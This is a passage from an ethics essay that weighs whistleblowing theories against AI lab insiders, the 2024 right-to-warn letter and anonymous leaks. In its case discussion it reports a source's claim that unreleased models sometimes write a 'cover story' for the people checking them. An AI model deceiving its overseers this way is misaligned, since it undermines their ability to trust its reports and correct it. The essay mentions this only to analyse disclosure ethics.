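Business ethicists started from a different problem, since a company can endanger people without abusing public power. Richard De George developed his criteria in the early 1980s, partly from the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought an employee may go public if a product or policy threatens serious harm and the employee has told a superior and then exhausted the internal channels, up to the board if necessary. Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think speaking out will work.

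Michael Davis criticised this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) because whistleblowers rarely prevent any harm. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the space shuttle *Challenger* after it had broken apart and its crew had died. Davis based the duty to speak on complicity instead. He argued that employees must reveal what they know when their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. The duty applies only if they have good grounds for believing this and it is true.

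Davis argues that whistleblowers act on conscience because they want to stop being accomplices. That describes Ellsberg, who felt guilty about his part in the war, and the Google employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" while worrying that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely.

### Does breaking state secrecy need more justification?

Suppose the NSA and a private lab have each trained a model that can break into most company networks, and kept it secret. An NSA employee who tells a newspaper overrides officials who answer to an elected president and to Congress, and may also alert hostile governments. A lab employee who does the same overrides executives whom citizens never authorized to decide what the public may know. Delmas's complaint about vigilantism hardly applies to the lab employee, so on this reasoning the NSA employee has more to justify.

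Citizens also have a stronger claim to know what the NSA does. It acts in their name, spends their taxes and could use the model against them, and they can't judge a programme they have never heard of. Walzer thinks the use of force abroad should always be open to democratic debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute objects that the American classification rules give no weight to informed public debate, so officials may properly classify a document even when releasing it would clearly do more good than harm.

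A private lab owes the public no such account of its ordinary business. Its customers can leave, and its staff agreed to keep its secrets, often for very high pay, so Boot's points about promises and the duties of a job apply to its staff too. But the duties of a job can also favour disclosure. The review essay *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* discusses a book by Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, who argue that members of an organisation have a duty to blow the whistle.

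How freely someone made the promise also matters. OpenAI could fairly expect staff to honor the confidentiality terms they agreed to when they joined, but it had a much weaker claim to the silence it demanded in its exit agreements.

Commercial secrecy has some democratic authority behind it too. Elected legislators wrote the trade-secret laws, and in 2016 Congress chose to protect confidential reports to officials but not disclosures to the press. An employee who goes to a reporter overrides that choice, though Congress made it before anyone had built models like today's.

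Officials can also challenge secrecy in ways that lab staff can't. Aftergood points to an American government panel that reviews disputed classification decisions. Between 1996 and 2012, it fully overturned 27% of the decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%. People probably appealed the most doubtful decisions, so these figures don't measure how much the government overclassifies. No outside panel can order an AI lab to release a test result, so lab staff have fewer lawful routes to try before leaking.

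The argument that private firms owe the public less than governments do is weakest when a product endangers people who never chose to use it. Someone who has never used a chatbot can't avoid an AI-designed disease by switching suppliers. Because the public's claim to information from a lab comes from this danger, it is narrower than a citizen's claim on the state. It covers what a model can do and whether the safeguards work, but not salaries or a late product launch. It covers training methods only as far as people need them to judge the danger.

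An AI insider therefore needs less justification than an official does for overriding the people in charge, but can defend fewer kinds of leaks by appealing to the public's right to know.

### Warning about a danger when nobody has done wrong

Many AI warnings would fail these tests because of their content, however carefully the insider behaved. Sagar looks for an abuse of public authority, Boot for grave government wrongdoing and Davis for serious moral wrongdoing. According to Thoelecke, the legal defence that Yochai Benkler proposed for leakers would similarly presume a leak reasonable if it exposed such things as human-rights violations, manipulation of public opinion, secret national-security laws or surveillance abuses. A lab that trains a dangerous model may have done none of these things, and may have broken no law or promise.

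Government employees sometimes give warnings of this kind too. Walzer describes Robert MacLean of the Transportation Security Administration, who told a reporter in 2003 that the agency was about to take air marshals off many long-distance flights to save money on hotels. The agency fired him, but he got his job back in 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 2015. MacLean was warning of a danger, not exposing a crime, but two years after the September 11 attacks people already accepted that hijackers were dangerous, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is at all likely.

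That disagreement can greatly change the moral case for a disclosure. Suppose an employee could release a test result that would cut the chance of an accident killing a million people by a tenth. If the original chance was 10%, the disclosure would save 10,000 lives on average. If it was one in 100,000, the disclosure would save one. If employees may rely on their own estimates, one who is frightened enough can justify almost any disclosure. Walzer sees this danger in whistleblowers with an ideological fixation.

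Boot proposes asking whether a reasonable person would have believed the disclosure served the public. This test rules out leaks based on fantasies, but it helps little when serious researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Delmas's argument about surveillance is more helpful. Two federal judges disagreed about whether the NSA's collection of phone records was legal. She argues that this did not weaken Snowden's case, because the public ought to have known about the programme either way. Similarly, when experts disagree about a model, that is a reason to let more of them see the test results, but not to accept the leaker's conclusion. However, Delmas was writing about governments, which need citizens' consent for what they do. Her argument works for an AI lab only if lawmakers, regulators or the people at risk could act on what they learned.

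Creating a risk can also be wrong in itself. A drunk driver wrongs the other people on the road even if nobody gets hurt. The law limits drivers' blood alcohol, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. The nearest thing in California is the safety framework that each large developer must now publish and follow. An employee who can prove that a lab broke its own framework has evidence of wrongdoing, which fits Davis's account and would fit Sagar's if it covered companies. An employee who thinks the framework is too weak may have a good argument, but does not have that kind of evidence.

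De George's criteria handle this problem better because they require a threat of serious harm rather than misconduct. But he thought whistleblowers had a duty to speak only if they had documents showing that the danger was both serious and likely. A one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe is serious but not likely, so his criteria would often permit AI researchers to go public without obliging them to.

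Walzer's idea of judging whistleblowers afterwards is hard to apply when a warning prevents a disaster, because the whistleblower may then look like an alarmist. But citizens can still decide whether they should have been told, and Walzer cares about that as well as whether the whistleblower judged the danger correctly.

### Ellsberg, the 2024 letter and an anonymous source

The table applies the tests to three cases, treating a lab as a government where necessary. The right-to-warn letter revealed no secrets, so it needs no special justification. The second case is harder. An employee publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, which the letter's signatories wanted companies to tolerate. The third case is a source like those who told Axios that unreleased models sometimes write a "cover story" for the people checking them. Delmas and Walzer discuss Ellsberg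 themselves, but the other verdicts are inferences from each writer's conditions.

| Test | Ellsberg | Disclosure the letter would protect | Anonymous source on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagar | Justified, though he released a lot | Only if it reveals wrongdoing | Not justified |
| Delmas | Justified | Justified if the public ought to debate the risk | Probably justified on the same condition |
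| Scheuerman | Justified | Only over a serious injustice | Probably not justified |
| Walzer | Justified | Only if the employee acts openly | Not justified |
| Boot | Justified | Only if it reveals grave wrongdoing | Doubtful |
| De George | Justified | Justified | Depends on earlier complaints inside |
| Davis | Probably a duty | A duty only if the lab is doing wrong | A duty only if the lab is doing wrong |

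Ellsberg passes every test. He had documents showing that officials had deceived the public, went to Congress first, held back the volumes on peace talks and stood trial. Walzer notes that most Americans seem to have come to agree with what Ellsberg did. He would still fail the strict standard that Brownlee finds in Rawls, since he did not warn the government before the *New York Times* published. That suggests the standard is too strict, because a warning would have let the government stop him.

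The signatories' conditions about internal channels and restraint resemble Delmas's. But the signatories also wanted protection for staff who reveal risks even if no one has done wrong. Sagar and Boot would not support this. De George would, if the harm was serious and the employee had raised the concern internally as far as the board.

The writers disagree most about the anonymous source. Sagar would accept anonymity only for gross wrongdoing, and a model that hides its reasoning is not obviously anyone's wrongdoing. Readers also have no documents to check. Walzer would call the source a leaker rather than a whistleblower because the source stays anonymous.

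Delmas defends anonymous whistleblowing because retaliation can be so severe. Describing how a model behaves also gives rivals little they could copy. She prefers lawful routes, but that may not count against these leaks, since staff were already arguing about the models inside the companies. Davis's account, unlike Delmas's, implies that a source who talks to a reporter and then goes back to training the model is still an accomplice if training it is wrong.

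These verdicts on the anonymous source would stay the same even if the source were entirely sincere, but some would change if there were proof that the company had lied to regulators about how well it could monitor the model. Deceiving regulators about a catastrophic danger could count as gross wrongdoing, and Sagar might then accept the anonymity too.
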